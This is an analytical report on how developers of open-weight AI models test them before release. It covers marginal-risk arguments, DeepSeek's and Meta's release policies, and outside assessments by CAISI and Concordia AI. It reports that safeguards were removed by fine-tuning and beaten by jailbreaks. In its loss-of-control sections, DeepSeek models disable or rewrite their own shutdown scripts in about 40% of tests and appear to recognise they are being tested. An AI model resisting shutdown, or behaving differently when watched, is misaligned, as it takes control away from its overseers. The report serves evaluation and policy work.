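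Open-weight models also need to be tested for how well their safeguards survive modification, which matters much less for closed models. Casper and colleagues found a large difference between what inventors of protective methods reported and what other researchers found. The inventors often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but in other researchers' tests the best methods lasted only several hundred training steps. If a developer defends an open release by saying its safeguards are hard to remove, a test by people who want to break them is much better evidence than the developer's own test.

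### Filters and monitoring

Service-level tests check whether filters catch harmful requests and whether monitoring detects people who split an attack across many innocent-looking requests. Filters and monitoring don't cover downloaded copies, so open release fully excuses a developer from running these tests for the weights themselves.

Some developers that release a model's weights, such as DeepSeek and Zhipu, also sell access to the model through their own service. That service works like a closed release and needs the same tests, so an analyst should assess it separately from the downloadable version.

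Some developers, including Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA, have published a separate filter model alongside the main one. According to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, such filters are trivial for users to disable, but they help to prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated misusers and give other companies safeguards to build into their products. Testing the filters is useful for those purposes, but good results would not justify publishing the weights of an otherwise dangerous model.

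### Whether removable safeguards make testing pointless

The case against testing open-weight models before release starts from a real difference, which is that people can change these models after release. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (August 2026) argues that a review of a closed model can examine "a defined artifact under controlled conditions", whereas an open-weight model "begins a different life once published". If people will change the model anyway, the developer's results may soon describe a version that few misusers run.

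People can remove filters and refusals after an open release, so tests of those safeguards are not a good basis for deciding whether to release. Tests of ability are much more informative, because every modified copy starts from the weights that the developer had before release. If those weights already contain the knowledge for an attack, most of the copies will too. A dangerous result is therefore strong evidence against release, while a reassuring result is weaker evidence for it, since someone may later get more out of the model than the developer did.

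Open release also makes mistakes last longer. Let *p* be the probability that an untested model is dangerous, *h* the harm it would then do each month and *t* the number of months until the harm stops. The expected harm from releasing it is *p* × *h* × *t*. Suppose *p* is 2% and *h* is 10 units. If the developer of a closed model notices the problem and withdraws the model after one month, the expected harm is 0.2 units. If copies of an open-weight model remain useful to attackers for two years, it is 4.8 units. A test that catches half of all dangerous models would prevent 0.1 units of expected harm in the closed case and 24 times as much, 2.4 units, in the open one.

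These numbers are invented, and the real difference could be smaller if a closed developer didn't notice the misuse, or if attackers could soon get the same help without the open-weight model. But the main point holds as long as an open release is harder to correct than a closed one. UK AISI describes publishing the weights of a dangerous model as a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Testing can also affect how and when a developer releases its model. Tse and colleagues report that Zhipu first gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, then offered it more widely through its service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. UK AISI adds that the lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to fix weaknesses using the best closed models before attackers have similar abilities without safeguards. This time may be short. Raschka (2026),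 in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind closed models on 3 December 2026 and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. His figures cover general performance, and the lag in a particular dangerous skill may differ.

### Results with and without safeguards

Bowen and colleagues want developers to report dangerous-capability results both with and without safeguards. They distinguish four possible combinations of results. The table adapts their advice for a hosted service and for open weights.

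| Without safeguards | With safeguards | Hosted service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability | Refuses reliably | Probably safe | Probably safe |
| No dangerous ability | Often complies | May be safe, but fix before a more capable model | May be safe, but fix before a more capable model |
| Dangerous ability | Refuses reliably | May be safe with restrictions | Unsafe |
| Dangerous ability | Often complies | Unsafe until safeguards improve | Unsafe |

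The third and fourth rows differ for a hosted service, so a developer with a dangerous model needs to know how well its safeguards work. The rows are the same for open weights, because no refusal rate makes it safe to publish a model that is dangerous without safeguards. A developer that reports only refusals has left out the result that should decide an open release.

Results with and without safeguards also help outsiders tell whether a model that did badly on a biology test lacked the knowledge or declined to answer. A poor score without safeguards suggests that it lacked the knowledge. If it scored well without safeguards and poorly with them, that suggests the safeguards lowered the score.

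In March 2025, few developers of either kind met this standard. Bowen and colleagues praised OpenAI for comparing the low-refusal and released versions of o1. Anthropic reported on low-refusal versions but not the released ones, and Google reported only on the released version of Gemini 1.5. Meta summed up its tests of Llama 3.1 for biological, chemical and similar risks in one sentence, without making clear whether the safeguards were in place. Alibaba had published a brief check of refusals for Qwen2, and DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation for V3.

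That review is now 21 months old, so it is a poor guide to what these companies do today. It does show that open developers were not the only ones to leave out the most informative test, since Google, which had a closed flagship model and strong ties to the safety community, left it out too. DeepSeek now has its own rule on testing without service filters.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

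Developers of open-weight models can filter dangerous material out of the training data, a safeguard that users cannot simply switch off because the model may never have learned the dangerous skill. Tse and colleagues call this one of the most durable defences currently available, and Casper estimates that it makes models about ten times as resistant to harmful retraining. Casper and colleagues describe a filtering method that used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents.

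Filtering pre-training data doesn't always work. OpenAI reports in the *gpt-oss* model card that it removed harmful content from the model's pre-training data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI's own research on the model found the filtering ineffective. They think filtering works best when it covers a whole scientific field, and that it may be harder for skills with both good and bad uses. Computer security is an example, because finding a flaw is the first step to both fixing and exploiting it.

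The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the model's training. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model scored 33%.

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, which might matter in an attack with many steps. But without the removal, the new model would have gained 57.5 percentage points over its predecessor, and the removal eliminated only 9.5 of them, about a sixth. Someone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro still gets a model that is far better at hacking than the previous version. Moonshot deserves credit for trying a measure that suits open release, and for reporting a result that doesn't make the measure look especially strong.

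A convincing test of such a claim would need several things:

1. **A matched comparison.** The two versions should differ only in the removed material. Otherwise, some other change in training might explain the lower score. Developers can do this with smaller models if training the full model twice is too expensive.
2. **No refusals in either version.** A model that declines a hacking task fails it, so refusals could pass for missing knowledge.
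3. **An attempt to restore the skill.** Testers would train the filtered model on hacking material and record how much data, time and money it took to get back to 90.5%. Casper and colleagues warn that even a model that withstands thousands of training steps may hold out for only minutes, at a cost of tens of dollars.
4. **Access to tools and documents.** Casper and colleagues describe a model that knew little about biological threats after filtering but could still answer questions about them when it had a relevant textbook or paper to read. A hacking model with a search engine might likewise look up much of what its developer removed.
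5. **More than one hacking test, and a test of defensive work.** The removal might have affected only the kind of task in the original test, or it might have made the model worse at fixing software.

The third and fourth items matter most for an open release. Filtering offers little protection if the model can regain the dangerous capability within an afternoon, however low it scored at release.

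### What open-weight developers report

In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) at the non-profit policy institute RAND argue that existing evaluation practices, largely made for closed models, fail to account for risks specific to open ones. They propose four approaches, labelled PE1 to PE4, and use them as criteria to review how developers evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four criteria, and most met none.

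Most developers met none of the criteria written for open weights. This is evidence against the view that open release explains their limited testing, because developers who had only skipped tests that make no sense for open weights should have done well on those criteria.

Casper and colleagues, who share an author with the RAND review, found much the same in a smaller sample. They read the documentation for the most popular model or family from each of the ten most-downloaded organisations on Hugging Face that had released language models in 2025. Six of the ten mentioned removing unsafe material from the training data, though two of them gave it no more than three sentences. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what happened when someone modified the model. Documents for Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and Google's Gemma 3 didn't mention such tests. gpt-oss is therefore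 a natural candidate for the one family that met all of RAND's criteria, although a model released between October 2025 and April 2026 could also have done so.

Both reviews probably understate how much testing takes place. Casper and colleagues stress that "no mention" doesn't mean a developer did nothing, and a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about a dangerous result. But both points apply to closed developers too. Open release gives a company no special reason to hide that it ran a test, even if it withholds the details.

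### The yardstick

The table below sorts the tests by how far open release excuses skipping them. One way to score a developer is to give one point for each reported test that open release doesn't excuse skipping, half a point for each that it partly excuses, and none for the one it fully excuses. The maximum is five points for an open-weight model without a hosted service. The weights are rough, but they change the ranking of developers in a sensible way, and they can make a developer's record look worse as well as better. Without them, any developer that reports two of the seven tests scores 29%. With them, a developer that reports only refusals and resistance to jailbreaks gets one point out of five, or 20%, while one that reports only capability without safeguards and capability with tools gets two points, or 40%.

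| Test | Does open release excuse its absence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability without safeguards | No | Closest to what misusers will run |
| Capability after further training | No | Anyone can retrain the model, and may restore skills its developer removed |
| Capability with tools and agent software | No | Users can add any tools they like |
| Acting outside human control | No | Equally relevant to downloaded copies |
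| Refusal rates | Partly | Removable, but still relevant to ordinary users and accidents |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Partly | Misusers have easier routes, but companies build products on the model |
| Service filters and monitoring | Yes, except for the developer's own hosted service | Downloaded copies run without them |

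## When a marginal-risk argument justifies less testing

A developer could accept that open release doesn't excuse skipping capability tests and still think they waste money. Suppose a company is about to publish a model that can help someone break into a hospital's network. If a rival's downloadable model already gives better help, withholding the new one protects nobody, so the company may see little point in measuring exactly how dangerous it is.

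This is an argument from **marginal risk**, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools make possible. If it held for most open-weight models, limited testing by their developers would be reasonable, and would be weak evidence about whether ties to the safety community make developers test.

### What the argument has to supply

Marginal risk is the difference between two expected harms:

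marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose criminals using existing tools do 100 units of harm a year, and would do 104 if a company offered its new model only through a hosted service, or 110 if it published the weights. The marginal risk of publishing is then 10 units compared with no release and 6 compared with a hosted release. The company should use the first figure if it is deciding whether to release the model at all, and the second if it already runs the hosted service. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) allow for both baselines in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They also warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, since its safeguards can fail too.

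Nobody can observe these harms in advance, so a developer has to estimate the difference. A serious estimate needs four things:

1. **A threat.** The developer should describe who would do what with the model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, suggests describing attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These details can change the answer, because a model that explains basic laboratory technique adds almost nothing for a trained virologist but may add a lot for a novice.
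2. **A baseline.** This should be a list of particular models and tools that the attacker could get on a particular date. A developer that compares its model only with a search engine, when stronger models are free to download, will overstate the marginal risk. One that compares it with a closed model whose filters would block the attacker will understate it.
3. **A measure of the added capability.** The developer has to give the new model and the baseline the same dangerous tasks under the same conditions, or compare how well people do with and without the model.
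4. **An account of defences.** Email filters already stop many scam messages, for example, whether a person or a model wrote them.

The list condenses a six-step framework by Kapoor and colleagues, who also ask how easily society could build new defences and what assumptions the analysis depends on.

### Where the argument came from

Kapoor and colleagues published their framework in February 2024, when governments were considering whether to restrict open models. The 25 authors were mostly academics, but some worked for organisations with an interest in openness, such as Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub. They used the framework to review seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from scams to biological weapons, and judged the risk analysis incomplete in six.

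They also assessed the marginal risk in two cases themselves. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Anyone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and non-experts find the result much easier to use than photo-editing software.

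Lambert's summary of the paper, that text-based models added very little risk, is more reassuring than the paper itself. Kapoor and colleagues mainly found that existing research was "insufficient to effectively characterize the marginal risk" for several kinds of misuse. A lack of evidence that a risk is large doesn't show that it is small, and one remedy is to run more tests.

Some of the reassuring evidence is also out of date. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully used open models to automate the search for software flaws. Epoch AI's experiment with GLM 5.3 and Firefox showed that an open-weight model can now do closely related work, though the attackers were researchers and the flaws were already known. On biology, Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding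 information for an attack. Bengio and colleagues report that by the end of 2025, several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

In the *Recommendations* of a July 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, found too little evidence on marginal risk to justify restricting open weights at that time or to conclude that restrictions would never be appropriate. It therefore advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with set thresholds and act if a model crossed them. It also wanted criteria for deciding which models should be tested before their weights became widely available, with the results made public where possible.

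In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues are more cautious about marginal risk. They present it as one approach to judging open releases, but call it complex in practice because a model's effect on risk after release depends so much on circumstances. They also write that developers should evaluate the risks of open-weight models before releasing them, to avoid catastrophic harm. In their view, this requires the tests used for closed models plus others that account for modified copies.

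A developer that cites marginal risk as a reason not to test is therefore going against the advice of the people who formulated the concept. The developer may still be right, but it can't cite them as support.

### From "we add little" to "we need not test"

The claim that a model adds little risk compares it with a baseline model. A developer that has never measured its model's skill at, say, planning a biological attack doesn't know how the two compare on that skill. The developer may be right that its model trails the baseline, but it can't show this. Measuring both models could justify a decision to publish, or to skip some expensive follow-up tests, but a marginal-risk argument can hardly justify skipping the measurements themselves.

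General benchmarks give a developer a reasonable first guess at how its model's dangerous skills compare with those of a downloadable rival. A model that trails the rival in mathematics, coding and general knowledge probably trails it in most dangerous skills too, but may still be ahead in some. Zhang notes that when Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, it had the best results of any model on tests of searching and browsing, although open-weight models generally trailed closed ones at the time. Bengio and colleagues conclude more broadly that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world risk.

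A developer can rely more on general scores when its new model trails the strongest open model by a wide margin. Suppose the new model trails by 5 points overall, and its gap in any one dangerous domain is normally distributed around that figure with a standard deviation of 10 points. The new model then has about a 31% chance of being ahead in a given domain, and about a 77% chance of being ahead in at least one of four independent domains. If the overall gap is 30 points, those chances fall to about 0.1% and 0.5%.

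The spread in this example is invented, and real domains are not independent, since a model that is unusually good at hacking may also be good at other technical work. But the example shows why it matters whether a model is somewhat behind or far behind. General scores make an unpleasant surprise unlikely when a model is far behind, but they are little help to a developer when it is only somewhat behind.

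A trailing model can also add risk that a comparison of scores misses. Bengio and colleagues point out that attackers may use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, because they can study it without limits or monitoring. Tse and colleagues add that a comparison at the time of release doesn't settle how much harm will follow. They say DeepSeek-R1's better reasoning, for example, made misuse more practical for anyone who got past its refusals. They also report that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models, so developers often make the marginal-risk argument without the comparison it requires.

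### The best case for lighter testing

The argument is strongest when a model is clearly less capable than one that anyone can already download. If a small developer's model solves 10% of a set of hacking tasks and a downloadable model solves 80%, a criminal who wants help with hacking will choose the downloadable one. The developer would still release its model even if worst-case fine-tuning raised the score to 25%, so an expensive test of this kind wouldn't affect the decision. Tse and colleagues accept this reasoning for models well below the closed frontier, for which they recommend lighter measures such as simplified evaluation.

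Several conditions have to hold for the comparison to be fair:

- **The same domain.** Trailing in hacking says little about biology.
- **The same treatment.** The developer should remove refusals from both models.
- **Similar cost to run.** The strongest open model may need a rack of expensive chips. A weaker one that runs on a laptop could still be the best model available to a person with little money.
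- **A gap larger than later improvements.** Further training or better agent software could close a narrow gap soon after release.
- **A baseline that will stay available.** If hosting sites were about to remove the stronger model, the new one might become the easiest to find.

Checking these conditions requires a short test in each dangerous domain. In the hacking example, the developer had to run the hacking tasks first to know that it could skip the fine-tuning test. The table shows how an analyst could treat the marginal-risk argument when scoring a developer's record.

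| What the developer shows | Tests it can reasonably skip |
|---|---|
| Its model is far behind a named downloadable model in the domain, with refusals removed from both | Worst-case fine-tuning and long agent tests in that domain |
| Its model is far behind on general benchmarks only | None until a short test in each domain confirms the gap |
| Its model is slightly behind in the domain | None |
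| No comparison with other models | None |

On the five-point yardstick for open-weight models, a developer in the first row for every domain would no longer need the points for further training and for tools, so it would be scored out of three. If it had run only the short tests without safeguards, its score would rise from one out of five (20%) to one out of three (33%).

This allowance helps makers of small or specialised models much more than the developers compared here, whose flagships are often among the strongest open-weight models. The developer of the strongest open-weight model in a domain cannot point to a better one. By Raschka's figures for general performance, Amazon's Ergo was 84 days further behind closed models than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was. Amazon could therefore try to argue that Ergo adds little risk beyond Kimi's, though it would need results for each dangerous domain.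 Moonshot could not use Ergo to make the same argument for Kimi.

### The moving baseline

Each open release can become part of the baseline for the next one. For example, suppose the strongest open model scores 40 on a 100-point scale of how much a model helps with severe harm, and developers agree that a release is acceptable if it scores no more than 5 points higher. The next model scores 45, which becomes the new baseline, and the one after that scores 50. After six such releases, the strongest open model scores 70. Together the releases have added 30 points, although every developer could truthfully say that its own model added only 5.

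The harm may not rise as smoothly as the score. Suppose a novice needs help from a model scoring at least 60 to complete every step of an attack. The fourth release is the first to reach that score, but its developer reports the same 5-point increase as the others. Holding each company responsible for its total increase would not help much, since six companies could each have made one of the releases.

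The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this problem to a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating up. Its remedy is to set a stable limit on tolerable risk before analysing marginal risk. In the example, a fixed limit of 55 would allow three releases and stop the fourth. Developers could also measure each new model against the best open model as of a fixed date, which would at least make the 30 points visible.

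Defenders of open release can reasonably reply that closed models and defences can improve too. If the best closed model rises from 55 to 85 while the best open one rises from 40 to 70, people who can misuse the closed model gain little from the open one. If better defences cancel 4 of the 5 points that each release adds, six releases add only 6 points of net danger. According to the 2025 report, stronger defences and a more resilient society could keep marginal risk low even as models improve.

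But it is a question of fact whether defences cancel 4 points per release or only 1, which would leave a net increase of 24. The answer probably differs by domain, since a software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer. Bengio and colleagues describe efforts to make society more resilient to AI as uneven and largely untested. In cybersecurity, an attacker needs only one of the many flaws a defender has to guard against, and Zhang cites early polling in which experts increasingly thought that AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term.

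The existence of better closed models also only partly supports a marginal-risk argument. A closed model belongs in the baseline only to the extent that attackers can get harmful help from it. Filters and account bans reduce that help, but they can't be assumed to eliminate it. Better defences can raise the marginal risk of the next release. If software companies fix every flaw that existing models can find, those models become much less useful to attackers, so a slightly better model that finds new flaws adds more risk than it would have before the fixes.

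The reply therefore shows that a rising score doesn't have to mean rising danger. To apply it to a particular release, a developer would have to measure what its model adds and give reasons to think that defences will keep up.

### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

DeepSeek has made the marginal-risk argument a written rule for publishing weights. It posted a 12-page summary of its policy on its website on 3 December 2026, about a week after Concordia AI's outside assessment of one of DeepSeek's models. ChinaTechNews reports that others have described the policy as China's first on severe AI risks written specifically for open-weight release.

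The process has roughly five steps:

1. **Test the model in four domains.** These are cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation such as large-scale deception, and loss of control, which includes a model copying or improving itself. According to Cheng (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, the tests ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in the release channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level.
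2. **Judge each channel separately.** DeepSeek tests any model whose weights it may publish with its service filters switched off.
3. **Assign a tier in each domain.** DeepSeek compares the model with the strongest downloadable models and the leading closed ones. It doesn't use an overall ranking, because a model that trails on average could still lead in one dangerous skill.
4. **Estimate the remaining risk.** Cheng reports that DeepSeek will record how severe and how likely each harm is, how uncertain the estimate is and why, and both the marginal and the cumulative contribution of the release.
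5. **Decide.** If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) lists pausing the release, switching to another version of the model and removing the dangerous capability as possible responses.

The tiers determine what DeepSeek has to do before publishing weights.

| Tier | The model's capability in the domain | Conditions for publishing the weights |
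|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analyse how close the risk comes to DeepSeek's red lines, apply safeguards, consider a phased release and get the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Document a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines, and get the committee's approval |

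Suppose the strongest open model scores 40 on hacking and the best closed model scores 60. A DeepSeek model that scores 55 is in L2 for hacking, even if it is in L1 for biology, so DeepSeek has to meet the L2 conditions for hacking. Cheng adds that in L2 the company will favour safeguards that keep working after release, which presumably include filtering the training data but not the filters on the company's website.

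Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the ethics committee has at least seven members from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It may invite outside experts when necessary. The policy also requires the people who evaluate a model to be independent of those who manage its release, according to ChinaTechNews. But a committee of employees is still under the company's control, and 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will always keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

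Under DeepSeek's policy, a low marginal risk doesn't exempt a model from testing. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that open-weight candidates must be tested without service-level safeguards. DeepSeek also could not put a model in L1 without some measure of its ability in each domain. A model in L1 doesn't need the red-line analysis or the committee's review, which is close to the lighter treatment that the best case supports. DeepSeek has weak ties to the safety community and publishes its main models' weights, yet it has decided that testing before an open release is worthwhile, so it is hard to argue that open release makes such tests pointless.

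The policy also partly addresses the moving baseline. Models in L1 cannot raise the open baseline, since by definition they are weaker than the strongest open model. Models in L2 and L3 can raise it, but DeepSeek has to compare them with its red lines, which should not change when other developers release stronger models. Recording the cumulative contribution could also help, if DeepSeek acts on the records.

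However, the L1 rule would let DeepSeek release a model without a red-line analysis if a careless rival had already published a slightly stronger one, even one beyond DeepSeek's red lines. The marginal risk might be small, but a single bad release by any developer would exempt every later model just below it from the analysis. The policy would be stricter if DeepSeek checked L1 models against the red lines whenever the strongest open model was close to those lines.

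The tests may have another weakness, because switching off the filters around a model leaves its trained refusals in place. Suppose a DeepSeek model could solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks but scores 40% because it refuses a third of them, while the strongest open model rarely refuses and scores 50%. DeepSeek would put its model in L1 even though its real ability belongs in L2 or higher. Published accounts of the policy describe tests without service filters but don't mention removing trained refusals or retraining the model towards dangerous skills. On the yardstick for open-weight models, a test with only the filters off would not earn full credit for measuring capability without safeguards.

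ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek's tiers depend on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, and that the company doesn't promise to publish its full analyses of safety margins for the most capable models. DeepSeek therefore only has to document the L3 margin internally. Two groups of experts could disagree about whether the same results show that a model has matched the strongest open one, and readers outside the company could not check either view.

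According to Cheng, DeepSeek promises that every future model card, the document that accompanies a release, will confirm that DeepSeek evaluated the model under the policy. The card will also name the domains covered, summarise the results, including any from outside testers, and give the reasons for release. This would be a change, because DeepSeek did not disclose an earlier risk evaluation, according to Chang and Hsiao in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*. The first model cards under the policy will show how detailed the summaries are.

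### Meta's rule

Meta also included a form of marginal risk in its release criteria. In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, it started from catastrophic scenarios rather than from rival models, and considered whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry one out. Meta said it would stop developing such a model if it could not reduce the risk. It would also withhold a model that gave significant help towards such a scenario without making it possible, until safeguards had lowered the risk.

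The word "uniquely" makes other models the baseline, because a model doesn't uniquely enable an attack that another model already makes possible. Read literally, Meta's 2025 rule has the same weakness as DeepSeek's L1 tier, because Meta's model can't be the only one to enable an attack once a rival has released one that does. But starting from scenarios has an advantage over starting from rival models, since a scenario such as a novice producing a dangerous virus stays the same from year to year, while the strongest open model may change every few months. Meta would also have to test a model to know whether it enabled a scenario, so the rule gave it no more reason to skip testing than DeepSeek's policy does.

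Meta's criteria have probably changed since then. Zhang cites a 2026 Meta document among the company policies in which crossing a capability threshold leads to more scrutiny and stronger safeguards. So when Meta said in October 2026 that Muse Spark Open met its framework's release thresholds, it may have been applying a different standard from the one it published in 2025.

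## Counting tests done by others

A developer that publishes its weights can also argue that it doesn't have to run every test, because other people will. If that's right, a thin testing record may have little to do with a company's ties to the safety community.

Outsiders test open-weight models, sometimes very thoroughly. But an outside test can replace the developer's own only if it covers the same risks and comes early enough to affect the release, and few do both.

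### Who tests open-weight models

People who have a model's weights can modify it, study its internal workings and keep testing the same version indefinitely. Outside testers of a closed model get whatever access the developer chooses to offer. In Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hanna Foerster, a computer science PhD student at Cambridge, says that some providers offer special access to researchers who study defensive security, but that academics who study offensive abilities find it much harder to get.

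Government institutes probably have the best combination of money, expertise and unpublished test questions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, runs Chinese open-weight models on its own servers. It mainly measures how far they trail American models, but its tests cover hacking and sometimes refusals of dangerous requests. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it estimated, based partly on non-public tests, that the model was about eight months behind the leading US models. DeepSeek's own figures suggested a lag of about two months.

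Commissioned evaluators work under contract to the developer. They depend less on open weights than other outsiders do, because the developer can give them access to a closed model. The contract determines whether they look at severe harm.

Independent researchers gain the most from open weights. They often study severe harm, but they choose their own subjects, so the coverage is patchy. Many test whether safeguards can be removed. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026) reports that researchers working with FAR.AI defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 models they tried. MacCarthy describes a demonstration by Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who asked a Chinese model without guardrails how to make poliovirus and got an answer. This shows that the modified model would answer, but not that its instructions would have worked.

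Some independent groups also test for loss of control. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, published an 87-page report in October 2026 on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a smaller relative of V4 Pro. *DeepSeek desactiva su propio apagado en 39% de tests* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model disabled its own shutdown script in 39% of tests in which it was only warned that it would be stopped. When it was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to between 2% and 2.56%.

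Cloud companies that host open-weight models can add their own filters and test the combination. They tend to test what their customers ask about, mostly refusals and jailbreaks. The cloud company Ubicloud compared four models on five safety benchmarks, and DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 78.9 out of 100 against 93.55 for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Such scores don't measure dangerous abilities, and a host may leave testing for those to the developer. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* page, which offers the model as a trial service, says that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed the model and refers readers to an outside model card.

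Businesses that build products on a model can test it on private data without sending that data to the developer. They usually test whether it works for their product. A hotel, for example, has no reason to test its booking assistant's knowledge of virology. A business may even report a worrying ability as a selling point. It-daily's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) praises the model for finding security flaws, a skill useful to both attackers and defenders.

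### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July but includes a stock-market value from 17 July, so it probably appeared at least a month after the model. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and did not use Zhipu's own service.

CAISI measured hacking ability with two sets of tasks. The first, ExploitBench, contains 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable version and the fix, and has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the average share of 16 milestones that the model reaches per flaw, from crashing the software to running arbitrary code. The second set contains difficult puzzles in which the model must break into a program to find hidden text.

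| Model | ExploitBench | Hacking puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking skills of any open-weight model at its release, roughly equal to those of Claude Opus 4.6 from February. Zhipu therefore couldn't have justified lighter testing by pointing to an open-weight model that was already better at hacking.

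The tests of safeguards gave mixed results. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as writing software for sabotage. It usually resisted even the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which involve building attacks and state no malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the US models did, though less often than other Chinese models. The biology test scored answers for willingness and detail but not correctness, so it can't show whether GLM-5.2 would help someone make a weapon.

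CAISI warns that safeguards "can be circumvented when self-hosted", which matters a great deal for an open release. CAISI did not remove GLM-5.2's refusals, so its results show only how easily people can misuse the model by writing prompts. For the capability tests, it switched off the service filters around the US models but left every model's trained refusals in place. GLM-5.2's hacking scores are probably still close to its real ability, since it refused none of the ten tasks that CAISI checked for refusals. The assessment included no worst-case fine-tuning and no test of whether the model would act outside human control.

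### Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released an updated V4 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, on 13 August 2026 and paid Concordia AI to assess it. The results appeared on 25 November, 104 days later. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia designed, ran and interpreted the tests, DeepSeek could not review or veto the findings, and the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. These are good terms, although an evaluator that hopes for repeat business still has some reason to be lenient. Concordia did publish several results that were unfavourable to DeepSeek.

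Concordia's assessment covered cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It compared the new model with DeepSeek's April version, GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that its dangerous capabilities were below those of the strongest open-weight and closed models in all five domains. The model could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help with tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work.

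In the loss-of-control tests, the model rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of cases without DeepSeek's filters and 12% with them. If the cases were the same in both conditions, the filters prevented about 70% of the rewrites.

The 40% is a less certain guide to behaviour in real use, because Concordia AI found frequent signs that the model recognised it was in a test, including on a shutdown benchmark. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might treat the shutdown script as an obstacle in a puzzle. Fangcun found a similar rate, 39%, for V4.1-Flash, which makes it less likely that a quirk of Concordia's set-up produced the result. But the rate dropped to about 2% after an explicit instruction, which suggests that it depends heavily on how the tester words the task.

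Concordia also attacked the safeguards with jailbreaks that it adapted to the model's responses. Safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the domain. The filters improved resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that FAR.AI had earlier called V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle in high-risk areas.

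Concordia made little use of the model's downloadable weights. It describes its method as black-box testing through an interface, which means sending requests and reading the answers without modifying the weights. An evaluator could do the same with a closed model if the developer switched off the filters. Concordia checked its logs for capability tasks that the model had refused, so refusals are less likely to have hidden much ability. It reports no worst-case fine-tuning test.

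### Whether outside tests replace the developer's own

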